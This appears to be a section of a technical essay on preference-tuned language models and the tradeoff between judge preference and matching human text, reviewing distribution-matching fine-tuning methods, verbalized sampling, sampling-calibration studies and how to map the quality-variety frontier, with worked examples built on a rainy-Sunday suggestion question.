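Suppose each rainy-Sunday suggestion is a perspective, and the reference model already matches the human mix of suggestions, which is also the target. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the optimal model suggests the film 37.5% of the time, bed 10.3%, bread 50.9% and the oven 1.3%. These are the same percentages as in the standard optimum at β = 1. In general, when the reference model already has the target mix, the new penalty works like a larger β that applies only to the choice of perspective. The wording within each suggestion still follows β = 0.1.

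Matching the mix exactly lowers the original objective by β KL(q‖p₀). In the example, the objective falls from 1.84 to 0.70. This is the same value as for a copy of people, because each suggestion has only one wording.

If a suggestion can be worded in several ways, a model can keep the human mix of suggestions and still raise preference by choosing the wording that scores highest. Suppose that for each suggestion, 80% of people use a plain wording and the rest use a friendlier one that scores one point more. A model that keeps the human mix of suggestions but always uses the friendlier wording raises the average score by 0.8. However, its text as a whole no longer matches human text, since the total variation distance between them is also 0.8.

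The practical version of the method pools answers across prompts, so it can achieve a marginal match even if the model answers each question one-sidedly. Dierking and colleagues argue that a marginal match is often the right goal, since users care more about the overall mix of answers than about whether the same question gets different answers.

The researchers ran two preliminary tests, each rewarding one side of one dimension while setting a target mix of answers for another. In the first, the average probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mostly because fewer answers were neutral. Both measures improved in each test, but they concerned different dimensions. The researchers also invented the target mixes, one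 of which put half of all answers at the two extremes, so the tests don't show that the model's spread of answers matches people's.

### Using real text as the target

Methods that compare the model's output directly with real text don't need a list of categories. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, introduce energy-based fine-tuning, which uses a frozen copy of the model to turn each completion into a vector φ. Training tries to make the average vector of the model's completions equal the average for real completions of the same text. Each sample's reward is

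2 φ(sample)·φ(real completion) − 2 φ(sample)·(average φ of the other samples)

The first term rewards similarity to the real completion, and the second penalizes similarity to the model's other samples. If φ only records which of the four rainy-Sunday replies appeared, the average reward for a reply is 2 × (human share − model's share). For the model that leans toward bread, this is 2 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.8 for bread and 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4 for bed. This reward is double MaD-RL's simplest reward with the human shares as the target.

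The researchers tested the method on programming and translation. It was as accurate as reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, more accurate than SFT, and better than either at predicting unseen text. The reinforcement learning models gained accuracy but matched the data less well than before training. So higher accuracy doesn't require a worse match to the data, at least for the small models in these tests. Accuracy is not the same as a judge's preference, though. The method also has its own tradeoff, because shrinking the second term brings outputs closer to the real completions but makes them less diverse.

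*Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, by the pseudonymous developer Rosmine (2026), measured both distance from human text and a judge's preference. Rosmine trained Qwen3 models on 185,000 cleaned web documents, using prompts and outlines that language models had written for those documents. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the method reduced an embedding-based distance from human text from 0.037 with SFT to 0.018. It also raised the win rate against the human documents, with GPT-5.4 mini as judge, from 24.5% to 40%. These comparisons use the best settings for each measure separately.

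These figures warrant caution. Rosmine offers its training method as a service but keeps the details secret, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment. The match is also incomplete. Stray non-English characters appeared in 8.1% of the model's texts and 0.1% of human texts, which alone implies a total variation distance of at least 0.08.

### Recovering variety with a prompt

Some variety survives post-training, and a different prompt is enough to bring it out. Zhang and colleagues, who attributed repetitive output to typicality bias, propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, for example, instead of a single joke. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, without reducing factual accuracy or safety. It probably works because a judge would mark down a list that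 repeats one joke.

Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured the share of possible answers to simple questions that a model covered in 100 answers. Llama 8B covered 92.4% when asked for all answers and 93.8% when also asked for probabilities. For GPT-4o, asking for probabilities lowered coverage from 92.8% to 87.2%.

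A model can cover the possible answers and still give them in the wrong proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it chose A every time. Across five such tasks, its choices had an average total variation distance of 0.52 from the requested proportions. When the researchers asked it to state the distribution or list examples in one response, the distance was 0.03.

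That contrast is partly built into the task, because the prompt already contained the proportions and the model only had to repeat them. In a more informative test, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each of 100 survey questions as 100 different people. The combined answers were at an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking the model once to estimate the percentages reduced the distance to 0.22, so it had information about human proportions that its individual answers didn't reflect.

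Post-training appears to widen the gap between requested and actual choices. In the OLMo 2 family, this distance grew from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Base models from three other families also sampled more accurately than their instruction-tuned versions, though still far from perfectly.

The title's "cannot" applies to a model that makes one choice per call without outside help. A program could have a preference-trained model estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, pick an option with a random number generator, and have the model write the reply. The choices would then follow the estimated human proportions, but they would be only as accurate as the estimate, and an error of 0.22 is still large.

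### How to find the frontier

Several of these methods improve both quality and variety. This is consistent with the tradeoff because, as in translation, it shows only that the earlier model was inside the frontier. The frontier is easy to calculate for the rainy-Sunday question, where the most efficient way to raise the win rate against people is to move probability from the lowest-scoring replies to bread.

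| Total variation from people | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 75% |

The leaning model wins 62% of its comparisons at a distance of 0.4, so it is inside the frontier. A model that suggests the film 40% of the time, bed 10% and bread 50% wins 64% at a distance of 0.3. The second model is better on both measures without moving the frontier.

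Whether a tradeoff appears therefore depends on what the models are compared with. Kulkarni and colleagues' models matched the target mix while scoring between 0.2 points lower and 10.4 points higher in accuracy than the fine-tuned models they started from, which suggests little or no tradeoff. But they were less accurate than models trained only for correctness. Under the win-rate bound, a model has to differ from human text only if it wins more than 50% of comparisons against it. Rosmine's model won 40%, so it could still gain preference by becoming more human-like.

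Tracing the frontier for real text would require hundreds of human replies to each of many prompts. Judges would compare these replies with one another. Researchers could then calculate, without training a model, how much the win rate would rise if better human replies became more common. The result would be a minimum estimate of the frontier, because a model might write replies that are better than any in the sample. The win-rate bound gives a maximum of 82% at a distance of 0.4.

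Next, the researchers would train copies of one base model to maximize reward minus λ times the divergence from people's replies to the same prompt. They would vary λ from zero to a very large value and repeat this with different methods and model sizes. New judges would compare each model's replies with human replies not used in training. The researchers would measure distance both with a detector trained on each model's text and by sorting replies into ideas, so that differences in punctuation wouldn't hide a match in content. If better methods and larger models kept raising the highest win rate at a given distance, the earlier models had not reached the best possible tradeoff. If the win rate stopped rising well below the theoretical maximum, the remaining gap would probably reflect the judges' tastes rather than poor training.
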